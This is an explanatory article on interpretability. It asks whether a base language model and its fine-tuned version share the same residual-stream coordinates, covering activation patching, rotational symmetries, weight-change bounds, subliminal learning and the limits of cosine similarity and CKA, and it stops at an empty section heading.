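# Do a base language model and its fine-tuned version share the same activation space?

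## What is assumed when activations are moved between a base model and its fine-tuned version?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually train one in two stages. Pretraining fits the network's weights to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or worked arithmetic, and produces a model with the same architecture but somewhat different weights. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, so a base model and its fine-tuned version are two checkpoints of one network.

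Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by copying activations from one into the other. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. If the base model does something it could not do before when given the fine-tuned model's activations, researchers infer that those activations contain part of what fine-tuning added. This inference assumes that a given pattern of activations represents the same thing in both models.

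### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds its own result to it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes from it. Although the formula doesn't show it, $f_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier token positions, because each layer has an attention step that moves information between positions. A second step, the multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately. Each layer only adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

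*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers "read" from and "write" to, both by matrix multiplication. Suppose layer 5 adds the vector $3u$ whenever the current token is a plural noun, where $u$ is a unit vector. Layer 12 takes the dot product of the stream with a direction $w$ in its own weights. If $w$ equals $u$, the result is 3 plus whatever else the stream contains along that direction. If $w$ is perpendicular to $u$, layer 5's vector contributes nothing. Layer 12 can receive the plural signal only because its reading weights match layer 5's writing weights, since nothing in the stream labels $u$ as the direction for plurals.

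The stream has room for many such links. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) often works in 64 or 128. Heads can therefore use separate subspaces without interfering with one another. What a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Fine-tuning can change both the weights that produce an activation and the weights later applied to it. It doesn't change the number of layers, the width $d$ or the tokenizer, as Sharma and Trivedi (2026) state in *Representational Inertia* for the pairs they study. Every activation in one checkpoint therefore has a counterpart of the same shape in the other, so activations can be copied between them.

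### One patch, step by step

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower and a second prompt that names the Colosseum instead. The experimenter records activations on the first prompt, then runs the second with one activation replaced by its recorded value. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the patched component matters for recalling the city.

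Cross-checkpoint patching reverses the arrangement: two models and one prompt. Call the checkpoint that supplies the activation the donor, $D$, and the checkpoint that takes it in the receiver, $R$. In the notation that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, and Sharma and Trivedi both use in some form, the patched run on a prompt $x$ is

$$R\big(x \mid do(h_l^R \leftarrow h_l^D(x))\big)$$

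where $do$ marks a replacement forced from outside. Either checkpoint can be the donor. Take a prompt that puts a key in Box M and a lamp in Box T and then breaks off at "Box T contains the", with the fine-tuned model as donor and the base model as receiver. A run goes like this:

1. The shared tokenizer turns the prompt into $T$ tokens, the same ones for both models.
2. The donor processes them, and the experimenter saves its residual stream at the entrance to layer $l$, a table of $T$ vectors with $d$ numbers each.
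3. The receiver processes the same tokens up to layer $l$. The experimenter overwrites its vectors with the saved ones, at every position or only at some.
4. The receiver's remaining layers run on the new vectors with the receiver's own weights.
5. The experimenter compares the score for "lamp" with the scores that the untouched receiver and the untouched donor give it.

In the fourth step, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) has the later layers compute their own attention keys and values from the patched state, so that nothing from the receiver's original run enters the computation. Zhou also patched a model's own state back into itself and reproduced its normal output scores exactly, a check that any such experiment can copy. For longer answers, Sharma and Trivedi repeat the replacement at each newly generated token. When the patch covers all positions, the hybrid is equivalent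 to the donor's early layers joined to the receiver's late ones, which researchers call stitching.

A successful patch shows that the copied state is enough to cause the change in that receiver, but not where the donor's weights store the ability. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier in the model.

### The entity-tracking experiment

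The method got its name, cross-model activation patching, from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to explain an odd side effect. Fine-tuning the base model Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at keeping track of objects in boxes, a task with no arithmetic in it. With seven boxes per prompt, Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, managed 82%. (Goat-7B came from LoRA, which trains only a low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix; FLoat-7B came from fine-tuning without LoRA.)

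Prakash and colleagues first found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that, on their own, match the full model's accuracy on the task. In the two arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone reached 73% and 72% accuracy, nearly nine tenths of what the full models achieved. The researchers then copied the outputs of groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same prompts. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying those of the heads that pass on the object's position in the text gave a smaller but substantial gain. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had rather than built a new one.

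They also noted that the transplant could have failed, since the fine-tuned models might have encoded the information in different subspaces or at different magnitudes. Its success is early evidence for a shared coordinate system, but the study covered only one task and three fine-tuned models with a common base, and the third model, Vicuna-7B, was used only to compare mechanisms. The transplant was also mild, because a head's output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so most of each vector still came from the receiving model.

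Later work that moved whole residual-stream states had more mixed results. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Du and colleagues in which success depended on the direction of transfer between the base and post-trained models, and on whether the property was knowledge, truthfulness or refusal.

### Why equal length is not enough

If both checkpoints have residual streams of 4,096 numbers, activations can be swapped between them without a software error, but the matching size doesn't show that the numbers represent the same things. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

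A layer can be written as $f(h) = W_{out}\, g(W_{in} h)$, where $W_{in}$ reads from the stream, $W_{out}$ writes to it and $g$ is the computation between them. For any rotation $Q$, we can build a second model with embeddings $Qh_0$, reading matrices $W_{in}Q^\top$ and writing matrices $QW_{out}$. Its first layer reads $W_{in}Q^\top Q h_0 = W_{in}h_0$, as in the original, and writes the original result rotated by $Q$. The same holds at every later layer, so its stream is always $Qh_l$. If we also multiply the final output matrix on the right by $Q^\top$, the two models agree on every input. Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer. For RMSNorm, a common variant, the argument still works after we fold the per-coordinate scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. A proposition in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the result to every invertible matrix for an idealized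 class of networks.

Patching an activation $h_l$ from the original model into the rotated copy makes the copy's layers compute $W_{in}Q^\top h_l$ instead of $W_{in}h_l$. For example, if $Q$ is a quarter turn in two dimensions, the original might represent plurals along the first axis and past tense along the second. The copy swaps these axes, up to sign, so the patch puts plural information on the axis the copy uses for tense. The patch therefore fails even though the two models are functionally identical.

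Something close to this happens in practice when two networks train from different random starting points. McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m, all with $d = 512$. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions, on one copy and applied it to the others. From the middle layers onward, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than a constant guess of the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of copies at each site, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Image models show a similar pattern. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compared two models of equal width but different pretraining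 data. The models arranged their inputs similarly, by a measure that ignores rotation, but their raw activation vectors hardly lined up.

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its activation space is much more likely to match the base model's than that of an unrelated model of the same size. This expectation rests on the shared starting weights, and the equal width of the two models' activations is not further evidence for it.

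### Three senses of "compatible"

People who call two checkpoints compatible can mean different things. The strongest claim is that they have a *shared basis*, which means that the same direction in the residual stream carries the same information in both. Their activations can still differ. The fine-tuned model's activations may have a larger component along a direction than the base model's, or have one on different inputs, even if the direction represents the same thing in both. If the activations were equal, patching them from one model into the other would change nothing.

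*Shared geometry* is the weaker assumption that one fixed map $M$, a rotation or a more general linear map, turns one checkpoint's activations into the other's, so that $h_l^F(x) \approx M h_l^B(x)$ across inputs $x$, with $B$ for base and $F$ for fine-tuned. The Pythia copies largely satisfy this assumption but do not have a shared basis. Patching is still possible in such cases, but only through $M$. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a fitted rotation for patching with separately trained models of different languages. The rotation matched representations far better than copying them unchanged at all 13 layers tested.

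The remaining claim is that the two checkpoints have *functional compatibility*, meaning that the receiver's later layers produce sensible output from the donor's state. One can test this by running those layers on that state.

A patch that copies activations unchanged needs a shared basis, at least for the directions that the receiver's later layers read at the patched positions. Without one, the experimenter cannot say that the donor's information about boxes, for example, arrived as information about boxes. But the experimenter observes only functional compatibility, meaning that the receiver still works after the patch. Fluent output is some evidence for a shared basis, but the output will also stay fluent if no later layer reads from the patched position. A patch can also disrupt the receiver even when the directions agree, because the copied state may fall outside the range that the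 later layers handled in training. Zhang and Nanda found tentative signs of such disruption even within a single model, when large random noise in the token embeddings upset the normal working of its attention heads.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested more directly for a shared basis by copying activations between an early and a final post-training checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems. Dalton copied in the state from a problem with the opposite carry digit, then subtracted the effect of copying in the donor's state for the unaltered problem. This removes any disturbance caused by crossing checkpoints. If the two checkpoints coded carries differently, the remaining effect should shrink when the state is copied from one checkpoint into the other. It did not shrink at layer 27, where the relevant contrast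 was −0.025 nats (a unit of log probability), with an interval that included zero. This is weak support for a shared basis because it rests on 15 pairs of problems, and on a separate controlled set, copying in the state never produced the full predicted answer, even within one checkpoint.

Functional compatibility can also hold at one layer and fail at another. Sharma and Trivedi fed base-model states into six fine-tuned models and counted degenerate responses, such as loops and gibberish. Pooled over layers, these made up at most 10% of responses in five of the models but 52% in Llama-2-7B, where the breakdown occurred when states were inserted beyond about 30% of the network's depth.

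What a patch can reveal depends on the token positions patched. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged states between training stages of two models that had to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. From the middle layers on, patching the positions after the text (the question and the answer cue) transferred the change that post-training had made to the judgments, while patching the text's own positions did not. A harmless patch on the text at that depth would therefore give little evidence about whether the two stages share a basis.

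The choice of directions can also determine the result. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a plane defined by Fourier components raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying coordinates along the 16 directions of greatest difference between the two models' activations recovered 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

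Results also vary with the prompts. Zhou fed a fine-tuned model's late layers the state from either its own early layers or the base model's, and measured how much more they favoured the fine-tuned model's preferred next token when the state was its own. For a model further trained on biomedical text, the difference was 0.283 logits (raw output scores) on biomedical prompts but near zero, at 0.018, on general prompts.

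## Why would fine-tuning keep the coordinates that pretraining chose?

A rotated copy of a model gives the same outputs as the original, so we can't tell from a model's behavior which coordinates its residual stream uses. In principle, a fine-tuned model could use different coordinates from its base model. The main reason to doubt this is that fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. A rotation also wouldn't lower the training loss, so training doesn't push the weights toward one.

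### Which changes of coordinates the architecture allows

If layers read the stream only through matrices, the construction that gives a rotated copy would work with any invertible matrix $M$, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others.

Normalization rules most of these out. RMSNorm divides each stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before a layer reads it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the next matrix can compensate for $M$ only if $M$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) times a single number. For example, suppose the stream is two-dimensional and $M$ doubles the first coordinate. The vector (0, 1) doesn't change, so neither does its RMSNorm output. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and its RMSNorm output changes from (1, 1) to about (1.26, 0.63). Halving the first coordinate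 afterwards gives (0.63, 0.63), which points in the right direction but is too short. The missing factor depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can supply it.

Most models then multiply each normalized coordinate by its own learned gain, which breaks the symmetry further. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if each gain must still apply to a single coordinate, the only remaining symmetries of an RMSNorm model are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. The proof requires that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public checkpoints. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, however, that merging the gains into the next matrix restores the full rotational freedom. If the gains instead stay in place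 as a diagonal matrix $D$, rotating the stream by $Q$ requires replacing each matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WDQ^\top D^{-1}$ rather than $WQ^\top$.

The optimizer also favors particular coordinates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, suspected that this is why some coordinates in trained models take extreme values. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes did so. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread over many coordinates, as they did when the same activations were randomly rotated. The model didn't need its preferred axes. Multiplying a random rotation into all the matrices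 barely changed the loss of a version with a simplified normalization, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as usual. The evidence that Adam was responsible was indirect, since Elhage and colleagues had only ruled out other explanations. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later reported a more direct test, in which a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent showed no preferred axes.

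Features tend to line up with the axes, so the coordinates that pretraining produces are not entirely random. But which feature lines up with which axis depends on the initial weights and the course of training, and a fine-tuned model inherits that assignment.

### Why training does not push the stream to rotate

Rotating the residual stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged only if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream absorbs the same rotation $Q$. *ARO* (2026) calls this a coupled rotation. If only one layer's writing matrix were rotated, later layers would read its output in the wrong coordinates.

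The loss gives no reward for making these changes together. Let $\theta(t)$ be the weights after we rotate the stream by an angle $t$ and compensate everywhere. The outputs don't depend on $t$, so the loss $L$ doesn't either, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(\theta(t))\Big|_{t=0} = \nabla L \cdot \theta'(0) = 0$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the direction in weight space that would rotate the stream. The rotated model matches the original on every input, so this is true for every batch of training data, and random variation between batches doesn't push the weights toward a rotation either.

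The argument is exact only for infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. Larger steps can drift, and Adam's rescaling can give a step some component along the rotation, which might add up over a long run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m pretraining run and found that a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint did worse than a constant guess on the other. After a fitted rotation, it explained 73% of the variance, compared with 91% on its own checkpoint. The fitted rotation was as far from no rotation as one that turns every direction by about 44 degrees. For separately trained copies, the equivalent angle is 90 degrees.

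That angle suggests the basis is not shared, but the interval covers nearly all of pretraining, including the early phase when most features form. The angle probably also overstates the change. In a tiny network that McCann compared between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the fitted rotation at the input was almost as large as a random one, but the autoencoder still accounted for at least 90% of the variance without any correction. A fitted rotation gives directions that barely vary as much weight as those that matter, and the fit for the low-variance directions is mostly noise.

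### How much rotation a small weight change allows

Suppose $Q$ turns every direction in the stream by the same angle $t$. Then $(Q - I)^\top(Q - I) = 4\sin^2(t/2)\, I$, and a reading matrix $W$ that absorbs the rotation changes by

$$\frac{\lVert WQ^\top - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F} = 2\sin(t/2)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result doesn't depend on what is in $W$. A matrix that fine-tuning has changed by 1% can have absorbed a global rotation of at most about 0.6 degrees, and only if none of the change went into learning the task. (Gains complicate the formula but don't alter the conclusion unless they are very uneven.)

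Rotating only a few directions requires a far smaller change to the weights. If $Q$ rotates a single pair of directions by 90 degrees and leaves the other 4,094 alone, the squared length of $Q - I$ is 4. For a matrix whose weights are spread evenly over the stream, the relative change is then $\sqrt{4/4096}$, or about 3%. A relative change of 1% would still be enough to rotate one pair by 26 degrees. The change is even smaller for directions that the matrix hardly uses.

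*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found average relative weight changes between 0.006, for Mistral v0.3, and 0.156, for the most altered of the Llama-3.2 models. Six of the eight families stayed below 0.05. Reinforcement learning alone can change the weights far less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports about 0.001 for a 14-billion-parameter model with all weights trained, and about 0.00016 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. The table converts these changes into angles, with the last column calculated for an evenly spread matrix and a 4,096-dimensional stream.

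| Fine-tuned model | Relative weight change | Most the whole stream can have turned | Most one pair of directions can have turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.00016 | 0.009° | 0.4° |
| 14B, reinforcement learning, all weights | 0.0011 | 0.06° | 3° |
| Mistral v0.3, instruction-tuned | 0.006 | 0.3° | 16° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.045 | 2.6° | any angle |
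| Llama-3.2, most altered model | 0.156 | 8.9° | any angle |

Even the largest of these updates is too small to rotate the whole space by much. Several are easily large enough to move individual directions, so the arithmetic doesn't show that any particular feature kept its direction. It also doesn't limit how far activations move, since small weight changes in many layers can add up to a large change in the residual stream without any change of basis.

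The token embeddings are another reason to doubt a global rotation, because they remain part of the stream at every depth. In the LoRA run, the embedding matrix didn't change, so that part of the stream stayed in the base model's coordinates, and a layer that switched to rotated coordinates would have misread it. In the run that trained all weights, the embeddings changed by 0.026%, enough to rotate them by about 0.015 degrees.

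Sweeney tested whether coordinates keep their places by finding, for each coordinate in one checkpoint, the coordinate in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly, ignoring sign. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate in the same position. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions, 100% did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which descends from the mathematics version, matched that parent on every coordinate, but matched the older Qwen2-1.5B, a separate pretraining run of the same width, on only 0.2%.

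This test rules out reshuffling and large rotations but not small ones, because a coordinate that had tilted by 20 degrees would probably still match itself. Weight averaging gives a second check. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different classification tasks and averaged their weights, and the averaged model scored 91% on one of the tasks. When Sweeney reordered and sign-flipped one copy's coordinates before averaging, without changing that copy's outputs, the averaged model scored 27%. Undoing the reordering with a fitted map brought the score back to 91%. If ordinary fine-tuning scrambled coordinates, the first average would have scored poorly too.

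### What separately trained models have in common

Models with no common ancestor can end up with different coordinates. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* paired models that had each learned a single language. It took one model's final-layer vector for a sentence and looked for the nearest of the other model's vectors for a pool of test sentences. When the first vector was left unchanged (the identity map), the nearest vector was the correct translation's 0.2% of the time. With a Procrustes map, the rotation that best aligns one set of vectors with the other, it was correct 88.7% of the time.

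Patching gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the vector for a country's name in a prompt about its capital with the English model's vector for a different country. When they rotated the English vector first, the other model shifted toward the new country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Patches from within the same model worked in 76 to 98% of cases. Unrotated vectors did worse than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that a vector in the wrong basis acts as a coherent signal for something else rather than as noise, which would make failed patches harder to interpret.

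These models also differ in vocabulary and training text, so they are an imperfect comparison with fine-tuning. McCann's Pythia copies are a better control, and they also needed a rotation.

A rotation does surprisingly well, given that training to predict the next token only determines a model's representations up to some invertible linear map. Murphy and Brostow looked into why, using vectors that describe what a model does with its stream. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They did this with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the earlier one. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, used it to carry over the vectors of 300 other words, and added those to the second model's stream. Then they compared the side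 effects on about 2,500 further words with those of the second model's own vectors. The correlation was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers, about 92% of the 0.85 and 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map. In tests that included image models, the share was as low as 81%.

Normalization is part of the explanation. Because it prevents stretching, what a model computes fixes the angles between its word vectors. Two models are related by a rotation exactly when these angles and the vectors' relative lengths match. Most of what the linear map adds to the rotation turned out to be a rescaling of individual axes. But normalization constrains each model separately, so it can't make two models agree. When Murphy and Brostow replaced it with a different operation in an image model, the rotation did no worse. They conjecture, but don't test, that models which learn from the same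 world recover the same relations among concepts.

If they are right, similar data is enough for shared geometry, but it leaves the rotation between two models undetermined.

### Does subliminal learning show the same thing?

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student model on sequences of numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to love owls. The student came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them (as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The effect seemed to depend on shared starting weights, since Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student had the same initialization but not when the models were initialized independently. They also gave a theoretical reason: under suitable conditions, a gradient step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same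 initialization in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the residual stream. The teacher's instruction shifts its activations along one direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's activations along nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed over half of the acquired preference. On this account, the trait does not transfer between unrelated models because each model's shift leaves its own traces in the numbers.

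The claim that a shared initialization is necessary turned out to be wrong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models that differed in initialization, training data, size and even architecture, though it was much weaker, at least in the small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. With the same initialization but a different order of training data, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When the initialization differed too, they were 19% and 0.8 points. In the OLMo models, however, sharing only the initialization was no better than sharing nothing (37% in both cases). And when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled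 numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs.

Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence for a shared basis. It is also indirect, since the student receives only the teacher's outputs, not its activations.

### Why rotated singular vectors are not a rotated stream

One result seems to contradict the arithmetic. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on an arithmetic card game and took the singular value decomposition of weight matrices before and after. The decomposition writes a matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, $\Sigma$ holds the factor by which the matrix amplifies each one, and the columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions. The amplification factors changed very little, by at most 0.005, but the directions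 seemed to move a great deal. In the example they show, the angles started at 25 to 30 degrees for the leading singular vectors and rose to 90 degrees.

Singular vectors can rotate a lot while the matrix barely changes. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing both zeros with 0.01 changes the matrix by 1% and its singular values by about 0.004, but rotates its singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. When two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix amplifies all directions in the plane of their singular vectors by almost the same amount, so a tiny change can determine which of those directions are the singular vectors. Large weight matrices have many nearly equal singular values, so large rotations, especially among the weaker singular vectors, don't imply that the matrix now responds to different information.

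The example matrix takes the 4,096-dimensional stream into the much wider inner space of a multilayer perceptron. Jin and colleagues describe keeping all the singular vectors and measuring angles between the spaces they span. On the stream side, all 4,096 vectors span the whole stream both before and after fine-tuning, so the angles there are zero, and the large angles can only come from the inner side. The paper's appendix, which tries to explain the rotation, also places it on the inner side. If a matrix $W_1$ takes the stream into a block's inner space and $W_2$ takes the result back out, the first can change to $RW_1$ and the second to $W_2R^{-1}$. The rotation $R$ cancels inside the block and never reaches the stream. Strictly, this works only where nothing nonlinear stands between the two matrices, so it applies to parts of attention and not to the multilayer perceptron.

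When fine-tuning turned the singular vectors, it changed the computation in particular matrices. A pure change of coordinates would not have affected performance, but fine-tuning had damaged the model's performance on a changed version of the game. Jin and colleagues recovered 70 to 80% of the lost performance by putting the base model's singular vectors back into the fine-tuned model, either for the top 20% of singular directions or for the first quarter of the layers.

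Two later papers, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), measure the same angles. The second restricts them to the leading singular vectors, which avoids comparing a whole space with itself. But the second paper's layer-by-layer curves average the output-side angles of seven kinds of matrix, and only two of these write to the residual stream. The outputs of the other five stay inside a block. Detecting a rotation of the stream would require checking whether the stream-facing sides of all the matrices had turned by the same $Q$.

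## What do cosine similarity and CKA tell us about a shared basis?

Comparing weights limits how far the residual stream as a whole can have rotated, but individual directions may still have changed. Many studies instead run the same text through both checkpoints and measure how similar the activations are, usually with cosine similarity or CKA. Both scores can be close to 1 even when an activation copied from one checkpoint into the other without adjustment would carry the wrong information, so high scores don't prove that activations can be moved freely between the two.

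### What each measure compares

Suppose both checkpoints process the same $n$ tokens, and $h_i^B$ and $h_i^F$ are the base and fine-tuned models' residual-stream vectors for token $i$ at some layer. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos_i = \frac{h_i^B \cdot h_i^F}{\lVert h_i^B\rVert\,\lVert h_i^F\rVert}$$

Studies usually report cosine similarity averaged over tokens. It depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If fine-tuning doubled every vector, the cosine would stay at 1, but patching a doubled vector into the base model would still disrupt it slightly. Normalization would remove the extra length from each later layer's input, but that layer's output would be added to a stream twice as long, so it would count for half as much as usual.

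Relative displacement, $r_i = \lVert h_i^F - h_i^B\rVert / \lVert h_i^B\rVert$, does depend on length. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the exact relation between the two measures, where $\rho_i$ is the length of the new vector divided by that of the old one:

$$r_i^2 = (\rho_i - 1)^2 + 2\rho_i(1 - \cos_i)$$

If the lengths are equal, this reduces to $r_i = \sqrt{2(1-\cos_i)}$. A cosine of 0.96 then means the vector has moved by 28% of its length, and a cosine of 0.99 means it has moved by 14%. The formula applies to a single token. Wu's summary figures are the square root of the total squared displacement divided by the total squared length, which gives long vectors more weight, so putting an average cosine into the formula only approximates them.

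Cosine similarity and displacement both compare vectors coordinate by coordinate, so both change if fine-tuning rotates the residual stream. They also change when the basis stays the same, for example when fine-tuning adds new information in the old coordinates.

CKA works differently. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Stack the base model's vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned model's as the rows of $Y$, then center both by subtracting each column's mean. The matrix $XX^\top$ now holds the dot product of every pair of tokens in the base model, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the fine-tuned model. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine between these two tables of dot products:

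$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If we rotate the second model's stream, $Y$ becomes $YQ$, but $YQQ^\top Y^\top = YY^\top$, so the score doesn't change. An overall change of scale cancels, and centering removes any constant vector added to every token. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

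Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points. They did not want the score to ignore every invertible linear map, and proved that a score that did would give the same value for nearly any two sets of activations once the width reached the number of examples. Ignoring rotation helps when comparing separately trained networks, but to patch activations between models unchanged, we need to know whether the stream has rotated. CKA is therefore evidence about shared geometry, but it can't establish a shared basis.

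A variant called CKNNA restricts the comparison to nearby tokens. In the definition that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use, $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbors in both models, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar K = XX^\top$ and $\bar L = YY^\top$ after centering,

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

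CKNNA ignores everything that CKA ignores, as well as how the model arranges tokens that are far apart. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, measuring it on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks.

### Two models that score well and still can't exchange activations

Suppose four tokens have base-model activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second model's activations are these vectors rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both sets have mean zero, so centering changes nothing. The rotation preserves every dot product between two tokens, so CKA is exactly 1. Each vector is perpendicular to its counterpart, so every cosine is 0 and every displacement is $\sqrt 2$ times the length of the base vector.

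Suppose a later layer of the base model reads the first coordinate. With the base model's own activations, it gets 2, −2, 0 and 0 for the four tokens. If we patch in the second model's activations unchanged, it gets 0, 0, −1 and 1. The two tokens that differed most on this feature now both have the value 0, so the patch fails completely even though CKA is 1.

The cosine would have revealed the failure here, but it doesn't always. In the second example, a token's activation is (10, $s$) in one model and (10, −$s$) in the other, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the token, such as whether a noun is plural. The cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, and the displacement is 0.20. After centering, the first coordinate is zero and the second differs only in sign, which doesn't affect the dot products, so CKA is again 1. CKNNA is also 1, because a reflection preserves all distances.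 But if a later layer of one model reads the second coordinate from the other model's activations, it will process every plural noun as singular.

Subtracting the mean before computing the cosine reveals this flip, because the centered vectors point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. But this check misses the flip if the first coordinate is instead 10 for half the tokens and −10 for the other half, independently of $s$. The mean is then zero, so the centered cosine is the same as the ordinary one, 0.98, and CKA is still 1.

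If a feature accounts for a share $p$ of a vector's squared length, reversing it lowers the cosine only to $1 - 2p$. Reversing a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the squared length leaves the cosine at 0.998. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the average direction accounts for about 0.02%. Cosines measured to two decimal places therefore can't rule out a change in a single feature.

Published descriptions of CKA don't always allow for this. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares pretrained and fine-tuned models layer by layer and takes a value of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged. That reading would miss the change in both examples. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which applies CKA to successive layers of a network, notes that a high score shows similar geometry but doesn't show that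 one layer is a copy of another. The same caution applies to two checkpoints. Reporting several measures together at least helps with the first example. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares models pretrained with low-rank and full-rank weights, and reports the average distance and cosine at each position alongside CKA.

### What inflates the scores

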